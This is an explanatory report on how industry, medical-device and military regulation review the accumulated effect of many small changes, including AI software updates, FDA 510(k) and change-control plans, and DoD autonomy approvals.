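A refinery fire in June 2000 followed an installation error and several later changes, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. In the 1950s, workers fitted a pipe connection incorrectly, and insulation then hid it. Before 1986, the refinery altered nearby pipework and removed a valve, which left the connection with too little support. In the late 1990s the unit ran badly, so staff stopped and restarted it more often. They tried to start it 19 times in the 11 weeks before the fire and succeeded seven times. The repeated stress probably helped to break the pipe. The escaping vapour ignited, but no one was hurt.

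A plant would now expect a management of change (MOC) request for removing a valve. Restarting a unit is an ordinary operation under an existing procedure, and even the nineteenth attempt does not obviously count as a change. The refinery's periodic safety report did not connect the valve removal with the repeated restarts either. Its 1997/98 revision concluded that the unit's controls were adequate to prevent a major accident.

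### Creeping change hazard identification

HSE found a similar weakness offshore in 2014, when it concluded from its inspection programme on ageing oil and gas installations that the industry had too few systems for dealing with creeping change. The Energy Institute, a professional body, then commissioned HSE's laboratory to develop a method, which the Institute published in 2017 as *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology*.

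In a conventional hazard identification study (HAZID), a team works through a list of keywords and discusses what could go wrong. A creeping change HAZID (CCHAZID) workshop has the same format, but its keywords focus on what has already changed. They cover equipment and infrastructure, the process, the workforce and organisation, and ageing plant. Where a single word prompted too little discussion, the developers wrote open questions instead.

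A CCHAZID workshop brings together engineers from several disciplines, managers, operators and maintenance staff. For each problem they raise, a scribe records the possible consequences, the existing safeguards and any follow-up action, with a named person and a date. Participants do not try to solve every problem during the workshop. The Energy Institute describes the method as a screening tool and suggests one day for a study, whereas updating a full hazard study typically takes days or weeks. It recommends using CCHAZID in addition to conventional studies, not instead of them.

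The main targets are changes that people in the organisation ought to know about but have overlooked. The choice of participants matters because one person may know that an alarm is unreliable while another knows that the plant now depends on it. Goff and Holroyd recommend ground rules on confidentiality so that junior staff can speak in front of senior managers. They also want the chair to be somewhat independent, for example by coming from another part of the company.

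### The three Centrica pilots

Goff and Holroyd tried the method at three energy sites owned by Centrica. The sites differed in complexity, and the researchers varied how much of each one the team examined.

| Site | Condition | Time spent | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | Simple, with few changes | Half a day on the whole site and half a day on one system | An ageing steam system was running more often than its designers had intended |
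| Onshore gas terminal | Complicated, with extensive changes and a recently updated hazard study | One day on one module | The team found fewer problems, but some remained |
| Offshore gas storage facility | Moderately complicated | One day on the whole site | An offshore supervisor who joined for the afternoon added a great deal of knowledge |

Across the sites, the teams found a new design that had received no human factors input, gaps in succession planning, and staff who needed training on new systems. They also found trouble keeping piping diagrams up to date and a need for rules on overriding automatic shutdowns. Many of these problems concerned people and paperwork, so inspecting only the equipment would probably have missed them.

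In the first two pilots, the teams scored each problem for frequency and consequence and multiplied the two scores. The researchers dropped this for the third pilot because it added little to the outcome, although they still ranked follow-up actions as high, medium or low priority. The scores may have added little because they applied to problems one at a time. A missing diagram and an inexperienced operator might each score low, yet together they could leave nobody able to isolate a leak.

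The gas terminal is the most informative of the three sites. After an incident, the company had changed the terminal extensively and updated its HAZOP, a hazard and operability study in which a team examines a plant section by section for dangerous deviations from normal operation. The CCHAZID team still found problems, which related to recent changes made to solve other problems. A plant can therefore accumulate new risks while improving its safety, even if its hazard study is up to date.

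This is some evidence that CCHAZID adds to a conventional study, but it comes from one module of one terminal. The pilots also measured what the teams found, not whether the follow-up actions prevented an accident.

The researchers found the discussion most useful when it covered something large enough to have undergone many changes, such as a whole site or a large section of plant. A committee that examined one pump, or one algorithm, would have fewer accumulated changes to find. For a study of a single item, Goff and Holroyd recommend starting with the site and its organisation before turning to the equipment.

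### The 2025 version by HSE and E.ON

Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues adapted the method with E.ON UK, which runs both large power sites and many small ones (*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, 2025). The Covid-19 pandemic had made HSE more concerned about creeping change because sites had altered shift patterns, postponed inspections and moved managers to remote work. But HSE's questionnaire on maintenance during the pandemic drew only seven replies, so it is weak evidence of how common such problems were.

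E.ON chose its first site based on the number of modifications and incidents, the level of hazard and the views of local staff. Because one team often manages several small sites, the company wrote two templates. The organisational template has prompts about lost experience, new contractors and changed responsibilities. The site template includes questions about whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms staff ignore, and whether changes have concentrated in one part of the system.

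The workshop covered the previous five years because the company judged that participants could remember that period reliably and that staff turnover had been low enough. This limit is sensible for a discussion that relies on memory, but it would exclude something like the badly fitted connection from the 1950s. Successive five-year reviews could cover a longer period only if somebody kept the results and read them together.

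Holroyd and colleagues describe three examples from the pilot:

- **A heat detector.** Staff had moved it away from a boiler because normal heat kept setting it off. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, but the change had not gone through MOC. The team saw that the detector might now miss a fire, and asked for an updated fire risk assessment and an independent safety case.
- **A containment wall.** The company had upgraded the barrier around a heat and power unit through MOC, so the team did not analyse it further.
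- **A heat recovery boiler.** It had undergone many changes, all of them through MOC. The team still asked for a new revalidation of its HAZOP to cover all the changes.

The heat detector case resembles the fifth change in the invented emergency department, where the screen began to hide alerts for patients with low scores. In both cases, people removed a real nuisance but became less likely to notice a rare emergency.

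The boiler is the more important example because the team departed from the workshop's rule. That rule excluded any change that had gone through MOC, on the assumption that reviewers had already dealt with its risks. Applied strictly, it would have excluded every change to the boiler. The team evidently recognised that reviewers can soundly approve each change without assessing the combined effect. But the team relied on judgment, and the method does not specify how many changes would require another team to do the same.

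The reported benefits are qualitative. Holroyd and colleagues write that the workshops helped set priorities, improved communication between departments and exposed unclear responsibilities. They do not say how many problems the workshops found or compare the method with another, and the organisations that developed this version also assessed it. E.ON still found it useful enough to plan reviews every five years. It is also considering an annual questionnaire for high-risk sites to help decide whether to hold a review early. That would combine a calendar trigger with a rough accumulation trigger, with little extra work.

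### Delta HAZOP

ExxonMobil developed a different method because its repeated hazard studies (HAZOPs) were finding less and less. Kenny (2019) reports in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* that the number of medium and higher risks discovered on a unit fell substantially with each study. The company may have fixed most of the serious problems, but teams that asked the same questions again may also have missed slow changes.

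Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* gives the example of an automatic shutdown that activates more often after a subtle change in the equipment. The drawings still show the same shutdown system, so a team that repeats a traditional HAZOP would miss the change. In a Delta HAZOP, the team studies what has changed since the last full study, using operating records as well as approved modifications.

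The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) sets out the procedure for the wider industry. Before the meeting, staff collect the previous study, management-of-change records, reports of incidents and near misses, and data on how often safety systems have had to act. The team then considers whether the changes, including those to staffing or occupied buildings, have increased hazards or weakened important safeguards. It does not use the guidewords of a traditional HAZOP. Team members need to know the unit very well because they are looking for small departures from how it used to run.

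Kenny describes a study of a petrochemicals unit in 2018. The unit's tall towers had safety valves that released material into the air, a design similar to Texas City's. An earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling the towers as low, partly because a high-level alarm would warn the operators. The study team found from the records that the worst-affected alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment, far more often than in earlier years.

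The cause was outside the towers, in an unreliable steam supply that forced the unit to shut down unexpectedly two or three times a year. During the restarts, the liquid could rise above its normal range and set off the alarm, so operators might come to regard the alarm as routine. Tests of the alarm had also dropped from several a year to one every three or four years. The team concluded that the risk was now medium. The unit had eight similar towers, so the study recorded eight medium risks.

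The steam failures changed how often restarts happened but not the towers, the alarm or the startup procedure, so an MOC reviewer would have had no obvious reason to reopen the assessment. The case is good evidence that operating data can reveal accumulated change that approval records do not show.

Evidence for the method's overall advantage is weaker. The first two Delta HAZOPs at ExxonMobil's Fawley site in England produced about half as many comments as expected from a traditional HAZOP, but more significant risks. Kenny, who worked for ExxonMobil, compared similar units rather than running both methods on the same one. The eight medium risks all came from one finding that applied to eight towers, so counting them separately makes the result look stronger.

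Delta HAZOP is best suited to a well-managed plant that has changed only a little. Kenny requires two earlier HAZOPs, while the IChemE Safety Centre requires at least one good study carried out while the unit was operating, and no significant incident since. Kenny also expects all modifications to have gone through MOC, although the team checks for any that did not. He suggests that a full HAZOP may be more efficient after a major rebuild, because it can cover hazardous interactions between many modifications.

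Kenny describes alternating Delta HAZOPs with full ones, while the IChemE Safety Centre permits several Delta HAZOPs in a row if the conditions still hold. Alternating them guards better against accumulated changes, because each Delta HAZOP follows a recent full one. With several Delta HAZOPs in a row, a mistake in the last full HAZOP could go undetected for decades.

| Method | What starts it | Point of comparison | What it can miss |
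|---|---|---|---|
| Management of change | A proposed change | The plant just before that change | Combined effects, and drift that nobody proposed |
| Five-year revalidation | Elapsed time | The previous hazard analysis | Rapid change between reviews |
| CCHAZID | A regular review, or signs of many changes | What participants know and remember | Changes that nobody present knows about |
| Delta HAZOP | A scheduled revalidation of a well-studied unit | Records since the last full HAZOP | Errors in that HAZOP, and anything nobody measured |

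### Applying these rules to AI

The US rule dates from 1992, but it can cover AI in a control room. An AI tool that ranks alarms or recommends settings would normally involve a new or revised computer program, which Appendix C counts as a change. The EU criteria also include IT programmes and control-room configurations. The first installation is therefore fairly easy to catch, but later changes are harder.

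Suppose software recommends a reactor temperature within the approved range, and an operator decides whether to accept it. Over a year, the operator comes to accept almost every recommendation, so in practice the software now sets the temperature. The temperature has never left the approved range, the software is the same, and the procedure still gives the decision to the operator. A plant could not catch this change with limits on physical conditions alone. It would also need limits on who or what may choose the settings.

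An update to the model may count as a replacement in kind. If the design specification requires only that the software rank alarms by urgency, almost any new model satisfies it and is exempt from review. A better specification would also state how accurate the ranking must be for rare faults, which alarms the software may hide and how long operators have to object. A new model that failed any of these conditions would need a review. As with the pressure transmitters, the safety of the exemption depends on which properties people check.

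The plant rules would have only partly helped the invented emergency department. Seven of its eight changes altered software or procedures, and the loss of the night nurse would count as a change under Fairfax's reasoning. All eight would have gone through the same procedure, whereas the hospital sent them to different people. Reviewers would also have had to retrain staff and update the written description of triage each time. But they could still have approved all eight changes one at a time.

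The five-year revalidation would have come too late. If the last full assessment was at month 0, the next would be due by month 60, almost three years after the patient with nausea arrived. Five years may be reasonable for pipework, but the hospital transformed its triage system in two years. The hospital would need a shorter interval or a trigger based on the number and kind of changes.

A hospital could adapt a CCHAZID workshop with few changes. The night nurse would need to attend, along with the people who manage the software, staffing and patient transport. They could discuss which alerts no longer appear, which checks depend on a person who has left, and what staff could still do if the software failed. As in a Delta HAZOP, they would also bring records, such as how often nurses object to a transfer within the five minutes allowed. A fall in objections could mean that the software had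 improved or that nurses no longer had time to look, and the team would have to examine individual cases to find out which.

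## When does a changed medical device need a new review, and can changes be approved in advance?

The FDA's approach to medical devices, unlike the US plant rule, explicitly covers the combined effect of successive changes. Each time a company changes a device it already sells, it must decide whether the new version needs new permission, and it is supposed to judge the total change since the last clearance.

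This rule covers most medical AI on the US market. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counted 1,247 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in December 2025. About 94% of them had 510(k) clearance.

### What counts as a significant change

21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) submission for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Because of the word "could", a manufacturer cannot wait for evidence of harm. Improvements count too, so a company that changes a device to help patients significantly more will probably have to submit a new 510(k).

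The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significantly" and "major" differently. Its non-binding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which it still lists as final, is meant to reduce this disagreement. The guidance applies to every software modification, including those a company calls a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. A companion FDA document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers changes to labels, materials and hardware. A manufacturer that changes both software and hardware has to evaluate the combination.

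For software, the FDA's flowchart has four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and stops.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, the manufacturer again documents it and stops.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, or does it require a new or different safeguard against such harm? If so, a new submission is likely to be necessary.
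4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the intended use? If so, a new submission is likely to be necessary. If not, the manufacturer documents the change.

Serious harm includes any injury that needs professional medical treatment. Software faults are systematic, so a manufacturer often cannot estimate how likely one is. In that case, the FDA advises judging the risk by severity alone. A change that could have a significant effect needs a submission even if its tests succeed. If test results are unexpected, the manufacturer goes through the flowchart again.

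The FDA's hypothetical examples show how fine the distinctions can be. In one pair, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree, and the manufacturer wants fewer false stops. If the manufacturer lets the instrument tip move further before the robot stops, it needs a new clearance, even if it has analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. It does not need one under the third question if it keeps the old limit and calculates the movement more accurately.

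In another example, a manufacturer automates a check that laboratory staff had done by hand. The software now looks for invalid characters in each sample's identification code and withholds any result with a bad code. The manual check was adequate and the new one is meant to be better, but the manufacturer must still submit the change, because a failure could lose or replace a patient's results.

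This is the closest the software guidance comes to a trigger for delegation, but it applies only because the manual check was a safeguard against serious harm. Handing a task from staff to software does not in itself require a submission. A company could automate a task that nobody had classed as a safeguard without answering yes to the third question.

### Five software changes

In this invented example, a program reads head scans in an emergency department and messages a stroke specialist when it detects signs of a possible blocked artery. When the FDA cleared the program, the message typically went out three minutes after the scan. A radiologist also reads every scan in the usual order, which protects patients if the message is late or missing. The manufacturer has concluded from clinical evidence that three extra minutes could significantly affect how well the program works. The manufacturer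 then makes five changes, none of which affects accuracy.

| Change | Typical delay | Added since the previous version | Added since clearance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security patch | 3 minutes | 0 | 0 | Document (question 1) |
| 2. Repair of a fault, restoring the specification | 3 minutes | 0 | 0 | Document (question 2) |
| 3. Support for more detailed scans | 4 minutes | 1 | 1 | Document (question 4) |
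| 4. Preview images for the specialist's phone | 5 minutes | 1 | 2 | Document (question 4) |
| 5. Analysis moves to a shared server | 6 minutes | 1 | 3 | Submit (question 4) |

The FDA's comparison uses the cleared version, so the fifth change brings the total increase to the manufacturer's threshold. A company that compared each version with the one before would find three separate one-minute increases and never submit anything. The company may keep selling the version with the first four changes, but it cannot sell the version with the fifth until the FDA clears it.

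The new submission must describe the fifth change, and should also describe earlier changes of a kind that the original submission would have covered. For example, the FDA says that an altered warning label belongs in the submission but a new version of a printer driver does not. The FDA should therefore learn about the new scan types and the phone previews, but probably not the security patch. It can then consider the accumulated changes together, but only once the manufacturer has decided to submit.

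The example is easy because every change affects the same quantity. Real changes might add a minute of delay, slightly reduce accuracy for older patients and make the screen more crowded. Nobody can add these up, so the manufacturer has to judge whether their combined effect is significant. Even with a single quantity, the manufacturer has to judge where the threshold lies, because the flowchart does not define "significantly" with a number. A company that had set its limit at five extra minutes would have documented all five changes.

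### The manufacturer decides

A manufacturer that concludes it need not submit a change for review keeps the analysis in its own files. FDA investigators can ask to see those files, but the agency does not approve the conclusion in advance. The FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require manufacturers to review and document design changes.

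Manufacturers know their devices best, and the FDA could hardly examine every patch. But manufacturers also have a reason to decide that a change doesn't need a new review, because they can then document it and release it as soon as their own checks are complete. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. For those that went through 510(k), the median time to clearance was 151 days.

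Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The proposal would have relied much more on manufacturers, who would have judged the risks and planned the monitoring. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency refused on 1 April 2026. The FDA argued that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next device competently. It cited one category of radiology software in which, over several years, it had put every submission on hold for reasons that included problems with performance testing or results. Many of those manufacturers had already obtained a clearance for similar software.

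This is useful evidence against complete self-assessment but weaker evidence about modifications, because a hold means the FDA wanted more information, and many of the submissions were presumably for new products. RSNA, the radiologists' society, drew a similar distinction when it objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that doctors often do not know the true answer when they see the output. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. So even expert users who look at every image are a poor substitute for a review trigger.

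Political pressure has also limited how often the modification rule applies. In July 2011 the FDA published a draft to replace its 1997 guidance, and manufacturers complained that it would require submissions for many minor changes. Congress agreed, and the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 ordered the agency to withdraw the draft, keep using the 1997 guidance and report to Congress before issuing a replacement. In a webinar on the eventual replacement, *Final Guidances on "Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change"* (2017), FDA staff described a consensus for keeping the basic structure of the 1997 text.

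### Predicate creep

Once the FDA clears the fifth version of the stroke program, later changes are compared with that version. Its delay is six minutes, and the company could add two more without reaching its threshold. The baseline therefore stays fixed only between clearances, and it moves in large steps over a device's lifetime.

The same thing can happen across products. To get a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, an already marketed device that may belong to a competitor. The new device must have the same intended use, and its technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once cleared, it can serve as a predicate for the next device. Predicate creep occurs when each device is equivalent to the last but the newest is very different from the first. For example, one program might mark suspicious areas on a scan,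 its successor might also rank those areas, and a third might rank the patients. A reviewer who compared each program only with the one before it could find every comparison reasonable.

Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate for a 2024 device had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates would have four or five links in a decade. Of the 141 different predicates, 137 had themselves come through 510(k), so tracing a device's ancestry usually leads to another comparison. The other four came through De Novo, the route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. About a third of the predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

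These figures show that there are many opportunities for predicate creep, but not how far any device has drifted, because the researchers counted links and did not measure how much the devices' functions differed. A product with a conventional predicate may simply do the same measurement by a newer method. Measuring creep would require comparing what the software and the doctor each decided with the first and last devices in a chain.

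Marketing can expand a device's role without new clearance. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of the AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised with capabilities beyond their cleared uses. A hospital that relies on such advertising would be delegating more to the device than the FDA assessed.

### Approving changes before they happen

Under the modification rule, a manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months needs a new submission each time the retraining could significantly affect the results. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the manufacturer submits with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need one, since the manufacturer can already make smaller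 changes after documenting them.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which describes them as follows.

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and how the device is expected to perform afterwards. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device for a particular group of patients within the population it already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device, whether the software will make any change automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended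 use.

**The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer chooses the pass mark in advance and commits to recording any unresolved failure and abandoning that change. Test data must stay separate from training data.

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

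If a company departs from its plan and the change is significant, it will probably need a new submission. If it sells the changed device without one, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring without surgery, has already been through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its performance in subgroups of patients also had to be no worse than the previous version's, within a statistical margin. If each update only had to match the last one within a margin, small losses could accumulate over many updates. Keeping the original targets limits that loss for overall performance. This description includes no fixed targets for subgroups, so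 a slow decline for one group of patients would be harder to catch.

### How a plan treats combined changes

The FDA recommends examining combined changes more closely in a plan than in the ordinary flowchart. The impact assessment should compare the device after each individual change with the unmodified device, then discuss how making one change affects another and describe the cumulative impact of all the changes. The protocol should include tests of the modified device against both the original version and the last modified one. Together, these comparisons can reveal both a sudden drop and a gradual decline in performance.

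One reason to keep a plan short is that each optional change doubles the number of possible versions of the device. Three such changes allow eight versions and ten allow 1,024, or more if hospitals receive different updates. A manufacturer can examine all the changes together and still miss two that are harmful in combination, unless it thinks carefully about how they interact.

The impact assessment is also a forecast, because the manufacturer writes it before making any of the changes. It mainly covers the changes listed in the plan, but the manufacturer can also make smaller changes outside the plan and document them in the usual way. The FDA tells manufacturers to check whether an unlisted change affects the risks described in the plan, but manufacturers do this check themselves.

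Plans also affect predicate creep. When a competitor uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the law requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This stops planned updates from entering a device's lineage unseen. The restriction ends once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the updates. In that review, the FDA expects a summary of the updates so it can understand how the device now performs, but it does not intend to re-examine whether each update was adequate. Understanding the device's current performance may still be enough to catch a problem.

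### Few devices have a plan

Studies disagree about how many AI devices have a plan, but all find that only a small minority do. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues counted plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices from 2024 alone. Carvalho et al. (2025) found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, which cannot be reconciled with Almarie and colleagues' count for that single year.

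Inconsistent public records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 34 radiology devices with plans, up to April 2026. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The paper also suggests that adoption is growing, since 22 of the 34 devices received clearance in 2025.

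The public summaries also leave out details an outsider would need to judge a plan. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 83% of the plans had a reported modification protocol and 72% had a reported impact assessment. The radiology review found no public mention of continuous performance monitoring or of a fixed level of drift that would prompt retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital cannot rely on an outcome trigger it cannot see, and it may not know which figures to collect itself.

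### Are limits set in advance enough?

Supporters say a plan sets the rules before anyone has an interest in bending them, because the manufacturer commits to limits, tests and pass marks while the FDA can still refuse the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that plans make regulation more efficient without weakening safety oversight, and that without them useful improvements could be delayed waiting for review. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake of plans a missed opportunity. The FDA suggested plans to Harrison.ai when it refused the exemption.

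If a manufacturer has no pre-approved plan for changes, it may decide after an update that the change was not significant, and the FDA may never hear of it. A plan requires the company to agree in advance what counts as a failure. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

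The objection is that a plan removes an occasion for review. An ordinary submission makes the FDA look at the device in its current form, possibly years after the original decision. Under a plan, the agency judges future changes at the start, when it knows least about how people will use the device. If staff later stop checking the output, the retrained model can still pass every test in the protocol, because the tests measure the software's accuracy. In its guidance, the FDA anticipates that manufacturers will monitor safety and performance, but it sets no general date on which a plan expires and the agency reviews the device again.

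A newer worry is that software may also take over the testing. Developers can use a language model as a judge to score versions of a system and select the best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans requires justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no standard of proof for such a judge. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selects, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this is practical. Without a check like this, a company could automate the review of its updates while the authorised plan stayed the same.

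Plans that approve changes in advance seem safest for narrow technical changes, such as compatibility with a new scanner, where the original tests still cover the important questions. They are less suitable where an update might change how much doctors rely on the device. In either case, giving the plan an expiry date would preserve most of the efficiency and restore an occasion for review.

### Europe's rule on significant changes

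In the European Union, private or public organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices, rather than a central agency. For the highest-risk devices, the Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices, control of changes depends more on the manufacturer's quality system, which the notified body audits. An outside assessor therefore follows a European manufacturer over time, while an American manufacturer deals with the FDA mainly when it submits something.

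The phrase "significant change" applies more narrowly, to older devices with certificates from before the regulation. Many of these devices may stay on sale for a transitional period, provided that their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. If either does, the manufacturer loses the transitional right and must have the device assessed under the new law. This is more drastic than requiring a new 510(k), because the assessor examines the device against current requirements instead of comparing it with an earlier product.

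MDCG 2020-3, the official guidance on the transition, gives examples of significant software changes. One is replacing required user input with a closed-loop algorithm, which acts on its own measurements. This makes delegation to software a direct trigger for review, and a clearer one than anything in the FDA's flowchart. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidance applies only to the older certificates, so this useful test will disappear with them unless regulators adopt it elsewhere.

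According to the same work, the device regulation has no direct equivalent to the EU AI Act's "substantial modification". The Act has its own exception for changes defined in advance, and the work treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model for such an exception. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, has also issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

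### What recalls can reveal

A recall is the closest thing the device system has to an outcome trigger, because it begins with a fault in a product already in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

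The early timing of the recalls suggests that many faults were present from the start or arrived with the first updates, which doesn't fit well with slow accumulation over many years. But recently authorised devices have had little time to accumulate anything, and a count of recalls cannot separate original design flaws from those introduced by updates. A recall of a device that contains AI also may not involve the AI.

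Recalls are also likely to miss gradual decline. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI after release, points out that slow deterioration is not a reportable event, so it does not enter the FDA's database of adverse events. A program that misses slightly more strokes each month may not prompt a report, because every missed stroke looks like an individual error. Someone has to collect the cases and look for a trend, as with the leaks on the Nimrod.

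### Decision support outside device regulation

All these rules assume that the software is a medical device. Much of the software that influences doctors is not one in law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

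- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or other measuring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

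On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on these criteria, replacing its 2022 version. The main change, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the agency issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for a revision of this size.

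When software offers one treatment instead of several, the doctor can only accept or reject it, so the software has more authority over the decision. The guidance therefore relaxes enforcement where doctors can end up delegating more to the software. This may still be sensible when only one treatment is reasonable, since listing bad alternatives wouldn't help.

A change to software can make it a regulated medical device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes a program that can stay outside regulation while it predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. If the developer adds unvalidated inputs or makes the program predict an imminent event, it becomes a regulated device. This works as an event trigger, provided that the developer notices and admits that the program is now regulated.

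A change in how people use the software does not make it a device. The fourth criterion concerns whether the developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not how often they do so. Doctors could accept every suggestion for a year without changing the program's status. An unregulated program also has no cleared version, so there would be no official baseline for settling a dispute about how much it had changed.

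The FDA may give more weight to delegation in future. In August, it issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper organises risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. If the FDA also applied the first criterion to modifications, making a device more independent could become a reason for review. The Chamber supports both criteria but wants the FDA to exclude functions that are not legally devices from the framework.

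### One hospital, many products

The invented stroke program depended on a safeguard outside the device, the radiologist who read every scan in the usual order. Suppose the hospital moves scans without a stroke message to the end of the radiologists' list. It also adopts a decision-support tool that recommends which patients to transfer, and a language model that summarises patients' records. If the stroke program misses a blocked artery, the radiologist may see the scan hours later than before. The transfer tool may also count the absence of a message as evidence against a stroke.

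The stroke program has not changed, so its manufacturer has no reason to use the flowchart. The developer of the transfer tool may have no device to submit. The hospital made the decisive change by altering the order in which people work, but the FDA's modification rules are addressed to manufacturers. The emergency department's eight changes could also go unreviewed, even if every supplier followed the rules.

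Manufacturers cannot easily fill this gap, because none of them sees the other products or the staff rota. The hospital does, although its knowledge may be spread over several departments. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate legal framework for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves. It would neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Such a framework would recognise the hospital as a developer, but to catch the reordered reading list, it would also have to cover changes to the workflow around products that the hospital bought rather than developed.

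## When does added autonomy send a military system back for review?

The FDA's modification rules bind manufacturers, so they don't cover changes a hospital makes around a device. The US armed forces specify, modify and use their own weapons, so one set of rules can cover both the machine and the people who work with it. For weapons with autonomous functions, those rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current public text took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version.

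The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is designed to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group". An operator who sends a drone against a particular formation of enemy tanks she has seen on a screen has selected such a group. If she sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, the drone selects the target, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

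### Two approvals before a weapon enters service

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs senior review twice. Three officials must approve it each time, and they verify different things.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
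| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, tactics and training have confirmed this |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |
| Later changes | No specific check | A monitoring regime is in place for changes in environment, data inputs and use |

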